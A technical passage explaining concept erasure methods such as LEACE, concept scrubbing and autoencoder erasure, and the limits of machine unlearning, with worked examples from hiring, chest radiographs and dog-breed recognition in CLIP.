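No sample can rule out every possible leak, but ruling out the leaks that a simple predictor could exploit is much easier. Research on concept erasure does this for representations, the vectors of internal activations that a network computes for its inputs. This approach also works when there is no column to delete, as is the case for a concept. If the hiring company runs cover letters through a language model, a career break for childcare may slightly shift hundreds of activations. An eraser is a function that changes all of these activations before anything else uses them.

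### Linear guardedness

Let X be the representation and Z the concept, with Z = 1 for applicants who took a career break and Z = 0 for everyone else. A linear predictor computes b + w·X, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average representation.

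Suppose first that every group has the same average representation. A linear predictor's average prediction is then also the same for every group, because it equals the prediction for the average representation. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. So always guessing that average prediction does at least as well as using the predictor.

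Now suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant. Under the logistic loss, the best constant guess is the share p of people with Z = 1, and at that guess the slope of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero. The slope is

E[(p − Z)X] = p · (E[X] − E[X | Z = 1])

It is zero only if the average for people with career breaks equals the overall average, and so equals the average for everyone else.

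For a yes-or-no concept, the covariance between X and Z is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages. Erasing the concept linearly therefore means making this covariance zero.

### How LEACE removes the covariance

Setting every activation to zero would also equalise the averages, so the eraser should change the representation as little as possible. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, does this in three steps:

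1. Whiten the data. Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every direction now has variance 1, and the activations are uncorrelated.
2. Project out the direction in which the whitened data covary with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹ and adding μ back.

If P is the projection onto the direction to be removed, the whole procedure is

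r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

When some activations are redundant, Σ has no inverse and a pseudo-inverse takes its place.

Take four equally common applicants with two activations each. The first two have career breaks and the others don't.

| Career break | Original | Whitened | After projection | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |
| Yes | (0, −1) | (0.45, −1.34) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |
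| No | (0, 1) | (−0.45, 1.34) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |
| No | (−2, −1) | (−1.34, −0.45) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |

The original averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the groups' averages differ only in the first activation. The simplest fix is to set that activation to zero, which changes the representations by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second activation, which reduces the mean squared distance to 1. The whitening makes this possible by accounting for the correlation between the two activations.

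Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) removes the covariance with a smaller mean squared change. The same map is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product, so the company doesn't need to decide which activations matter most.

### What LEACE did to language models

The first tests used BERT, a language model from 2018, and Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender from BERT's last layer no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

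Belrose and colleagues also compared how often the classifier recognised women and men of the same profession. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure makes the average representation the same for all women and all men, but a new linear classifier can still recognise female and male surgeons at different rates.

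Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough, because later layers process the edited activations further. Editing every layer with erasers fitted to the original network may also fail, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. Concept scrubbing therefore edits the layers in order. It fits LEACE to the first layer's input, applies the edit, runs the edited activations through that layer, and repeats these steps for each later layer.

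Belrose and colleagues used this to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from two families of language models. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, labeled by an automatic tagger, and tested them on about four million more. The table gives the bits the model needs per byte of text, where fewer is better.

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech erased | Guessing by word frequency |
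|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL, an earlier linear method, did more damage, with results between 3.16 and 4.69 bits across the seven models tested.

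The Pythia 12B result is a reason for caution. After scrubbing, the model predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies, which doesn't use context at all. Removing one grammatical category shouldn't make predictions that bad, so the edits probably damaged other things the model needs. Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on much narrower concepts, with measurements of how the model's behaviour changes.

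### Equal averages, different sizes

Suppose a single activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability for people without a career break, and 2 or −2 with equal probability for people with one. Both groups have an average of zero, so the activation already linearly guards the concept and LEACE changes nothing. But a classifier that uses the activation's absolute value can still separate the groups perfectly.

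Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Suppose the groups are equally large and the rule guesses "career break" whenever the activation exceeds 1.5. It is right about everyone without a break and half of those with one, or 75 per cent overall. The LEACE theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, and the share of wrong guesses is not one, although Belrose and colleagues describe LEACE as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Ordinary logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so it would not detect the concept.

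A network could easily do the same. If its next layer computes the absolute value of the activation, the groups get the values 1 and 2, and a linear predictor can separate them. Concept scrubbing would remove this information at the next edit, but any information that becomes linearly predictable after the last edit would remain.

Tests on real representations found large leaks of this kind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of CelebA photographs from four image networks. It used 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. The paper measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

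| Who tries to infer the erased attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear predictor, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear predictor, on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.5 in the first row is not evidence of safety, because LEACE guarantees that result on the data used to fit it. The second row is slightly higher because the eraser equalises averages in a sample, and the population averages differ a little.

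This sampling error grows with the number of activations. With 768 activations, as in these networks, and 5,000 people in each group, the averages would still typically differ by about 0.55 standard deviations after erasure. A linear predictor that used exactly the right direction would have an AUROC of about 0.65. Making the remaining difference ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data.

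### How much can survive perfect erasure?

Protection against every possible predictor requires the erased representation S to be independent of Z, which is the same condition that Xu and Strohmer set for released outputs. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much of the original representation can survive this. They show that if S is independent of Z, then

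I(S; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

Here I(S; X) is the mutual information between the erased representation S and the original representation X, and H(X | Z) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty left in X once the concept Z is known. The bound makes sense because erasure must remove the part of X that identifies the concept and can keep at most the rest.

For example, suppose the biographies describe female nurses, female surgeons, male nurses and male surgeons, all equally common, and each type has its own single representation. If the eraser outputs s₁ for all nurses and s₂ for all surgeons, its output identifies profession but carries no information about gender. Each gender has two equally likely professions, so H(X | Z) is ln 2, or about 0.69, and this eraser reaches the limit.

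But an eraser can reach the limit and still be useless. Suppose it maps female nurses and male surgeons to s₁, and female surgeons and male nurses to s₂. The output is still independent of gender and I(S; X) is still 0.69, but the output reveals the profession only to someone who also knows the person's gender. One of Xu and Strohmer's measures of usefulness has the same problem.

The construction that Chowdhury and colleagues use to reach the limit assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each belongs to only one group. It also assumes that the groups' probability distributions are the same up to relabelling, so if one group has two representations with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the other must too. The eraser can then pair up representations with equal probabilities.

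Chowdhury and colleagues hold that the limit is out of reach when the distributions differ. That seems to be wrong, because an eraser that makes random choices can reach it if it has enough different outputs. Suppose the two representations in group A have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and those in group B have 0.8 and 0.2. Three outputs are enough:

| Output | Probability in both groups | Comes from in group A | Comes from in group B |
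|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.5 | The first representation | The common representation |
| s₂ | 0.3 | The second representation | The common representation |
| s₃ | 0.2 | The second representation | The rare representation |

The output has the same distribution in both groups, so no one can infer the group from it. Anyone who knows the group can recover the original representation from the output, so I(S; X) equals the limit of 0.60. If the eraser used group A's distribution for the outputs, an option Chowdhury and colleagues consider, I(S; X) would be only 0.43.

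The assumption of finitely many representations is harder to avoid. Chowdhury and colleagues justify it with word embeddings, since a language has finitely many words. But nearly every new cover letter produces a vector that the company has never seen. The company would have to estimate the distribution of vectors in each group, which takes an enormous amount of data in hundreds of dimensions.

In tests on artificial data with known distributions, the method erased the concept completely. It was also used to erase gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI text embeddings. On these embeddings, it leaked less information about the concept than the other methods did, but the proof of perfect erasure did not apply because the distributions were estimated.

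### Erasure with an autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a pair of neural networks for continuous representations. The encoder turns X into the erased representation S. The decoder receives S together with the true value of the concept and tries to reconstruct X. They train both networks to minimise

(reconstruction error) + λ · (dependence between S and Z)

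The decoder receives the concept directly, so S doesn't need to contain it. In the example with activations of ±1 and ±2, the encoder could keep only the sign. The decoder then recovers the number from the sign and the group, and S is independent of the group because both signs are equally common in each. This method can therefore remove all information about the group from S without losing the activations, which LEACE could not do in this example.

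Simai and colleagues measure the dependence between S and Z with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares them through many nonlinear functions at once. With a suitable choice of functions, its population value is zero only if S and Z are independent.

The main theorem assumes that the concept Z and some other content U are independent, that together they produce X, and that both can be recovered from X. If the reconstruction is perfect and S is independent of Z, then S retains all the information in U, which is the most any eraser could keep.

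The theorem assumes independence from Z, which alone protects against every predictor, so it does not prove that the concept is gone. It does prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, nothing else was lost.

Even then, the scrambled eraser for nurses and surgeons meets both conditions. Simai and colleagues rule out such cases with a further assumption, which holds, for instance, if nurses and surgeons are not equally common. They need this assumption only for changing a representation from one concept value to another.

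Finite training doesn't ensure either condition. The dependence penalty is only estimated from batches of up to 16,384 examples, and the optimiser may not find the best encoder. Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the conditions, not to the outcome of training.

In one of their own experiments, the reconstruction was far from perfect. They passed the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, through an autoencoder that compressed them to 512 numbers, and used the result to generate text. Perplexity, which measures how many next words the model is effectively choosing between, rose from 3.44 to 2,807 when they replaced the activations with versions for a different concept value. Reconstructing the activations without changing the concept degraded the text in the same way, so the cause was reconstruction error.

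The autoencoder nevertheless does better on Bias in Bios than earlier nonlinear methods. Obliviator, the strongest of these, has one version that uses the profession labels during erasure and one that, like the autoencoder, doesn't. Each row compares the methods at about the same level of gender leakage, using figures reported by Simai and colleagues.

| Source of the representations | Accuracy of guessing gender | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
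|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7 per cent of the time, because 53.7 per cent of the biographies are of men. Simai and colleagues describe 56 per cent accuracy as approximately random, but the BERT result is 2.3 points above this baseline and the LLaMA result is more than 9 points above it, so their test network can still recover some information about gender.

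The test was fairly demanding because they trained a network with five hidden layers three times to guess gender and reported its best accuracy. For each method they chose the best of five training runs, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

The assumption that the content is independent of the concept fails in this dataset, because women are more common in some professions than in others. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made part of the content depend on a concept with four values. Their test network stayed near chance accuracy (25 per cent) even when the content fully determined the concept. But as this dependence grew, the autoencoder lost more of the part of the content that depended on the concept.

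A failed attack on the trained autoencoder doesn't prove that the theorem's guarantee applies to it. Belrose and colleagues point out that a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect. They conjecture that no efficient method can block every nonlinear predictor while preserving the other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

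### When the task reveals the concept

Hospitals sometimes share representations of medical images instead of the images. Suppose a hospital wants others to be able to detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, from representations of chest radiographs. It doesn't want them to learn whether a patient had a chest tube, which is part of the patient's treatment history. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so the two are closely associated.

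He and colleagues studied this case with 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. A pneumothorax appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of the images without one. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone, without seeing a representation, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.886.

The hospital might accept that inference, since it wants to share the diagnosis. It would then want to know whether the representation reveals anything more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which He et al. call conditional leakage. Preventing linear conditional leakage requires the average representation to be the same for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, whereas LEACE equalises the averages over all patients.

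They prove that these two requirements conflict whenever the task and the attribute are associated and the representation keeps some linear information about the task. For example, a linear score whose average depends only on the diagnosis, say 0 without a pneumothorax and 1 with one, would average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, which is possible only if the score has the same average for both diagnoses and so carries no linear information about the task.

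If the score stays useful after LEACE, it has to treat patients with the same diagnosis differently. Suppose a pneumothorax still raises the score by 1 in both groups. These average scores then satisfy the requirement:

| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 |

Both rows average 0.11 once we weight them by how common each diagnosis is. But a patient with a treated pneumothorax now scores barely higher than someone with neither condition, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube.

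Nonlinear methods face the same conflict. If S is fully independent of the tube but still carries information about the diagnosis, it must also carry information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Even without an association, independence doesn't prevent conditional leakage. In the scrambled example with nurses and surgeons, anyone who knows a person's profession can work out their gender from the output with certainty, even though the output alone carries no information about gender.

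### Erasing within each diagnosis

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which uses the same whitening and projection but removes different directions. For each diagnosis, it finds the direction in which the representation covaries with the tube among patients with that diagnosis. It then projects out both directions, or only one if they coincide. The hospital needs labels for both the diagnosis and the tube to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the same map to every image without knowing the diagnosis.

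The main experiment used RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. He and colleagues fitted the erasers, trained the attackers and tested them on different patients. The table gives the AUROC for each purpose:

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
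| Inferring the tube from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Inferring the tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The fourth row shows that the representations still reveal something beyond the diagnosis after LEACE. An auditor could miss this by comparing only the 0.804 in the third row with the 0.886 that the diagnosis gives by itself.

The loss in task performance also follows the predicted pattern. With LEACE, the linear classifier distinguished untreated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.808. For treated pneumothoraces, the AUROC was only 0.614, although these had been easier to distinguish using the original representations.

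Task-conditional LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear accuracy lost to LEACE, with practically the same conditional leakage. It looks worse in the third row because it leaves the permitted association in place. Neither method stopped neural networks from inferring the tube.

Its guarantee also relies on little data for one of the groups. The hospital had only 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for fitting each eraser, which is very few for estimating a direction among 768 activations. On new patients, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (AUROC 0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released data itself, this linear leak disappeared with task-conditional LEACE but remained with LEACE.

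Another existing defence subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without tubes, including the part that comes from their different diagnoses. This made it easier for a neural network to infer, within each diagnosis, whether a patient had a tube than it was from the original representations, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image network.

In the 85 CelebA pairs, the strength of the association, measured as the difference between the two groups' rates for the task attribute, ranged from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, the AUROC among photographs with the same task label was still between 0.860 and 0.900, so conditional leakage was high across this range. But the task-conditional method had a clear advantage only in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it removed about two thirds of the loss that He and colleagues attribute to LEACE's requirement. Across all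 the pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

If the hospital is sharing representations for only one task, erasing the concept within each value of the task label keeps them more useful. If recipients shouldn't be able to infer the concept at all, even from the task label, the hospital has to accept a larger loss of usefulness. This is the same choice as between equalised odds and statistical parity for a model's decisions.

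### What has to stay the same

The guarantees hold for a particular distribution of data. In the example with activations of ±1 and ±2, suppose the company starts recruiting in another country, where three quarters of the applicants in each group have a positive activation. The two groups' averages rise from zero to 0.5 and 1, so a linear classifier can now detect the concept, even though the network and the eraser are unchanged.

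They also depend on labels for the concept. If the company's reviewers label only the applicants who mention childcare in their cover letter, the eraser makes the average activations the same for labelled and unlabelled applicants. Applicants who only have a gap between two jobs may produce a different pattern of activations, and much of that pattern can remain after erasure. The guarantee applies only to the concept as labelled, which may be just part of what the company means by a career break.

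LEACE also protects only against linear predictors judged by a convex loss, and the task-conditional version protects only against the same kind of predictor within each value of the task label. Full independence would protect against every predictor that sees only the representation, but not against someone who combines it with other knowledge about the person.

Finally, all these methods assume that the network producing the representations stays fixed. If the company trains it further, the activations change and the eraser may no longer fit, which is a particular concern for language models that others can fine-tune. Erasure also leaves the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the original network and an applicant's cover letter can recompute the unerased representation. Even concept scrubbing only edits activations while the model runs, and whoever runs it can leave the edits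 out.

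## What should a certificate of concept removal compare the model with?

Unlike concept erasure, certified unlearning needs a dataset for the hypothetical retraining, and naming a concept doesn't determine which dataset to use. Suppose the hiring company wants to remove the concept of career breaks for childcare from its model. Its reviewers have found ten cover letters that mention such a break, and the training data contain many more unmarked ones. The company could try to match a model retrained without the ten letters or one retrained without any such letter, and these two models can be very different.

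### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are separate problems and that researchers have used the word "unlearning" for both. They call the first untraining and keep "unlearning" for the second. Let A(D) be the result of training on the data D, S the forget set, S_full the complete concept set, and U the procedure that changes the trained model. The two goals are then:

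- Untraining: U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without S).
- Unlearning: U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without S_full).

U receives the same forget set in both cases. To unlearn the concept, U has to generalise from the ten marked letters to the unmarked ones, but a record-deletion certificate covers only untraining.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains one star and two circles. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the others in the data. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong and everything else right. The example assumes that a model trained without circles and stars would misclassify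 them all.

Untraining can also change nothing at all. Suppose 1,000 past applicants took a career break for childcare and the company interviewed 30 per cent of them, against 50 per cent of similar applicants without a break. A simple model estimates the interview rate for people with breaks by averaging their past decisions with those of ten imaginary applicants at the general rate of 50 per cent. If the letters that the company finds are typical, retraining gives these estimates:

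| Letters found and deleted | Letters left | Estimated interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30.2% |
| 10 | 990 | 30.2% |
| 900 | 100 | 31.8% |
| 990 | 10 | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50.0% |

For the ten marked letters, the company could leave the model unchanged and still match a model retrained without them almost exactly. Even if the company found 99 per cent of the letters and the model unlearned them perfectly, its estimate would move only halfway to that of a model that had never seen such a letter.

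The result of untraining generally depends on two kinds of influence. Self-influence, the memorisation measure described earlier, is a training example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. Cross-influence is its effect on predictions for other examples. If the forget set has little of either, untraining leaves the model unchanged. If it has high self-influence but little cross-influence, only predictions for the forgotten examples get worse. If both are high, predictions for other examples get worse too.

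A model trained with differential privacy needs no update to untrain a single record, but it may have learned the concept very well from all the records together, and unlearning the concept would require a large change.

The distinction also affects which tests are appropriate. An attacker who can't tell whether the ten letters were in the training data has found no evidence that untraining failed. The attacker might still detect that other letters about career breaks were in the data, which would show that the company hasn't unlearned the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data. In those experiments, methods that worked when the forget set contained every corrupted example failed badly when it contained only some of them.

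### Where does the complete set come from?

Untraining and unlearning have the same goal if the forget set is the complete concept set. Triantafillou and colleagues mention one other case, in which deleting the forget set destroys whatever the remaining examples had in common, but they don't expect this to happen in practice. The goals would also coincide, trivially, if the company had interviewed people with and without career breaks at the same rate, because the estimate above would then be 50 per cent whichever letters it deleted.

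A class label gives a complete list only if the concept is the label itself. If the company abolishes the "refer" outcome, the table contains every applicant with that label. But if the company wants the model to forget what makes someone suitable for another department, the list should also include suitable people it rejected. Similarly, a photograph labelled "truck" may also show several automobiles, and deleting the automobile class leaves that photograph in the data.

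For gender, the complete concept set is the whole table, so the company has to correct rows instead of deleting them. Blanking the gender column removes all the information about gender only if no other column is a proxy for it. Otherwise the company would also have to remove every trace of gender from the other columns, and there may be no single correct way to do that for a cover letter.

The forget set may also fail to identify the concept. Suppose the ten letters all come from mothers who took a break for childcare. They fit the concepts "career break for childcare", "career break of any kind" and "mothers". U produces one distribution of models from these letters. If that distribution is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the retraining references for two of these concepts, the references must be indistinguishable from each other at 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. At ε = 0.1, the probability of any outcome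 under one reference could exceed its probability under the other by at most about 22 per cent, plus the small δ term. If the references differ by more than this, U also needs a description of the concept as input. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete forget set doesn't uniquely specify a behaviour, and offer their definition as a sketch.

For a convex model, the company can allow for a limited number of missed letters. In logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, each missed letter changes the gradient on the corrected data by at most 1. If the company misses at most m letters, it can add m to its bound on the gradient residual and certify a match with the model retrained without the complete set.

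It could estimate m by having reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen letters from a pool of 10,000. If they found no further examples, it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 30 remained. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, each missed letter adds about 44 to the standard deviation of the noise, so 30 letters add about 1,300. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants and λ = 1,000, this could shift each weight by about 1.3. Without noise, the whole weight vector has a length of at most 10. The guarantee would also depend on the reviewers recognising the concept whenever they saw it.

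Some capabilities have no natural complete set. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition, giving the example of edge detection, which an image network can learn from almost any photograph. Similarly, the hiring model may notice a career break by comparing the end date of one job with the start date of the next. It could learn to do this from any CV, so deleting every CV with a gap might not remove the ability.

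### Moving the data away from a domain

Another option is to set a target for the training data. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2026), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, describe the unwanted domain as a probability distribution p₁ and the domain to keep as a second distribution p₂. They then look for edited data whose distribution p satisfies

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

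The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p₁‖p) is the average of ln(p₁(z)/p(z)) over examples z drawn from p₁. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as examples typical of p₁ become less likely under p. So α measures removal, and ε measures the damage to the domain that should stay. This ε is unrelated to the one in a certificate.

For normal distributions with the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between the averages divided by 2σ². Let K be the divergence between the unwanted and the retained domain. The smallest possible damage for a given amount of removal is then

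ε = (√α − √K)² for α ≥ K

and zero for smaller α. If K = 4 and the company wants α = 9, the damage is at least (3 − 2)² = 1. With σ = 1 and the unwanted average at 0, the retained average is at 2.83 and the edited data would need an average of 4.24, well beyond the retained domain.

Deleting all the unwanted data gives p = p₂, so α = 4 and ε = 0. A target of α = 9 would therefore make the unwanted examples less likely than they are under a model that never saw them. If the aim is to match such a model, more removal isn't always better.

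Allouah and colleagues mainly want to achieve part of the effect of full deletion while deleting fewer examples. In the simplest version of their method, the company computes the average of the retained examples, ranks the unwanted examples by their distance from it, and deletes the farthest ones. The experiments on text and images use variants of this ranking. The table shows what share of the unwanted examples they had to delete to achieve half the effect of full deletion on the artificial data, or to halve the model's initial accuracy or recall on the unwanted domain in the other experiments.

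| Unwanted domain | Random deletion | Selective deletion | Saving compared with full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, similar domains | 65% | 18% | 82% |
| Artificial data, distant domains | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Online comments with profanities | 100% | 85% | 15% |

An incomplete forget set can also leave much of a concept behind. In the real data, deleting cat photographs had little effect until half of them were gone. The theory for normal distributions predicts a similar pattern. If the two domains supply the same number of examples and the model learns only their overall average, α starts at 25 per cent of K. Deleting a random half of the unwanted examples raises it to 44 per cent, and deleting the rest raises it to 100 per cent.

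Selective deletion has the largest theoretical advantage when the domains are similar. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on ε for random deletion falls with the square of the number of unwanted examples left. For selective deletion, once few unwanted examples are left, it falls with the fourth power. Making the bound 16 times smaller then means cutting the remaining unwanted examples to a quarter with random deletion, but only to half with selective deletion.

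These savings don't amount to removing a concept. A network with half its original accuracy on cats still recognises many of them, while one retrained without any examples of cats would never answer "cat". In the first row of the table, 82 per cent of the unwanted examples remain in the data, and the method counts as successful because the fitted normal distribution has moved.

A more flexible model could learn the remaining examples separately. Suppose it perfectly reproduces the data left after random deletion, and unwanted examples make up a share w of that data. Then p is at least w times p₁ everywhere, so α can't exceed ln(1/w). Reaching α = 3 requires w below 5 per cent, however different the two domains are.

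### Does the model get worse on the unwanted domain?

Allouah and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. If a model minimises the expected logarithmic loss on the edited distribution, then its loss on the unwanted domain exceeds the best possible loss there by at least

α − KL(p₁,ₓ‖pₓ)

where p₁,ₓ and pₓ are the distributions of the inputs alone, without the labels. The subtraction is necessary because a classifier doesn't have to predict its inputs. Only a change in the relation between inputs and labels makes its predictions worse.

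Suppose 90 per cent of applicants in the unwanted domain have had a career break, but only 10 per cent of those in the edited data have. In both, the company interviews 30 per cent of people with a break and 50 per cent of people without one. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.8 · ln 9, or about 1.76, all of which comes from the inputs. The guaranteed rise in loss is therefore 1.76 − 1.76 = 0. With enough data, the model learns the 30 per cent rate from the few applicants with breaks who remain, so it predicts decisions in the unwanted domain as well as a model trained on that domain.

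So a large α is not evidence that a classifier has forgotten a domain that differs mainly in its inputs. A model that predicts the whole example, such as one that estimates the probability of an entire cover letter, has no separate input, so all of α counts as a rise in loss.

The domain may also contain information that the model needs. In a dataset for detecting toxic comments, 8.6 per cent of the comments contained profanities, and many of the signals in these comments also help to recognise toxic comments without profanities. Performance on the other comments barely changed until 60 per cent of the profane ones were deleted, but dropped sharply when all of them were.

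The company could combine this criterion with certified unlearning by choosing which examples to delete based on their effect on the data, then certifying that its model matches one retrained on the edited data. A smaller forget set makes certification easier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with logistic regression, deleting 2,500 images instead of 5,000 would lower the residual bound for a single Newton step from about 55,600 to 13,200. But someone must first identify the unwanted examples. Allouah and colleagues identified them using class labels for the cats and a list of keywords for the profanities, and they treat finding such examples in less orderly data as a separate problem.

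### Removing knowledge without the training data

People who want something removed from a model often have no access to its training data. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) proposes that they should be able to request the removal of knowledge or an ability directly. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data for many uses. Regulators, business customers or product teams might ask, for example, for a model to stop recognising a particular dog breed while still recognising dogs.

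Tan and Gong tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They collected 200 training photographs for each of 99 dog breeds and chose some breeds to remove. They didn't use CLIP's own training data, or photographs of the breeds that the model was supposed to keep. For a photograph x of a forgotten breed y, their method minimises

max(0, m + similarity of x to y − highest similarity of x to any other breed)

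This pushes the correct breed down until another breed beats it by the margin m, and then stops. Two penalties keep the model's scores for the other breeds, and for broader groups such as retrievers, close to their original values. In the main experiment, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Original CLIP | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the forgotten breeds | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Naming the broader group of the same dogs | 86.2% | 88.2% |
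| Naming the other breeds | 65.6% | 54.6% |
| Average on several other image collections | 83.2% | 82.5% |

The loss is zero once another breed outscores the correct one by a sufficient margin, so the model can still rank the correct breed second. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

A second experiment tested whether the forgetting carried over to a different collection of pet photographs. Tan and Gong compared their method with three others. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the images to be forgotten. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on images to be retained, which here were the same photographs labelled by broader group. Negative preference optimisation is a version of gradient ascent designed to avoid excessive damage.

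| Method | Accuracy lost on forgotten breeds, original collection | Accuracy lost on forgotten breeds, new collection | Other accuracy kept, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Gong's method | 97.9% | 27.2% | 97.9% |
| Negative preference optimisation with a penalty | 91.4% | 35.0% | 96.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 96.8% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 87.6% | 77.0% |

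The percentages are relative to the original model. The two methods that best balanced forgetting and usefulness on the original photographs did worst on the new ones. They had mostly trained the model to misname the forgotten breeds in one kind of photograph. The other two methods worked much better on the new photographs, but did more damage to the rest of the model. Tan and Gong conclude that none of the existing methods, including their own, solves the problem.

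The scope of a concept also caused problems. In another test, the model had to forget whole groups of dogs, such as retrievers and setters, and all their breeds. After negative preference optimisation, it named the right group for only 8 per cent of these dogs but still named the right breed for 24.5 per cent. Someone who checked only the group names would have missed this. In a harder example from Tan and Gong, a request to remove a public figure leaves open whether the model should also forget what that person did.

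### What replaces the retrained model?

Tan and Gong list no reference model for this kind of request, and they acknowledge that the field has no accepted standard for measuring its success. This is a serious problem for a certificate. A new version of CLIP trained without any pictures or mentions of pointers might name them more than 2 per cent of the time, because it could connect the word with other hunting dogs, or it might name them less often. Without that model, nobody can say whether 2 per cent is too high, too low or about right. A developer who controls the training data can approximate that model by filtering out the concept and training again, but the people Tan and Gong have in mind can't.

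The definition of untraining doesn't help here. If none of the collected dog photographs was in CLIP's training data, deleting them from that data changes nothing, so the original model meets the definition exactly, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, while naming 93.4 per cent of the dogs correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues note that forget sets for large language models may also lie outside the training data, and they suggest broadening their definition of unlearning to allow for this. Even then, the reference would be a model trained without the complete concept set, and the person making the request can't identify that set.

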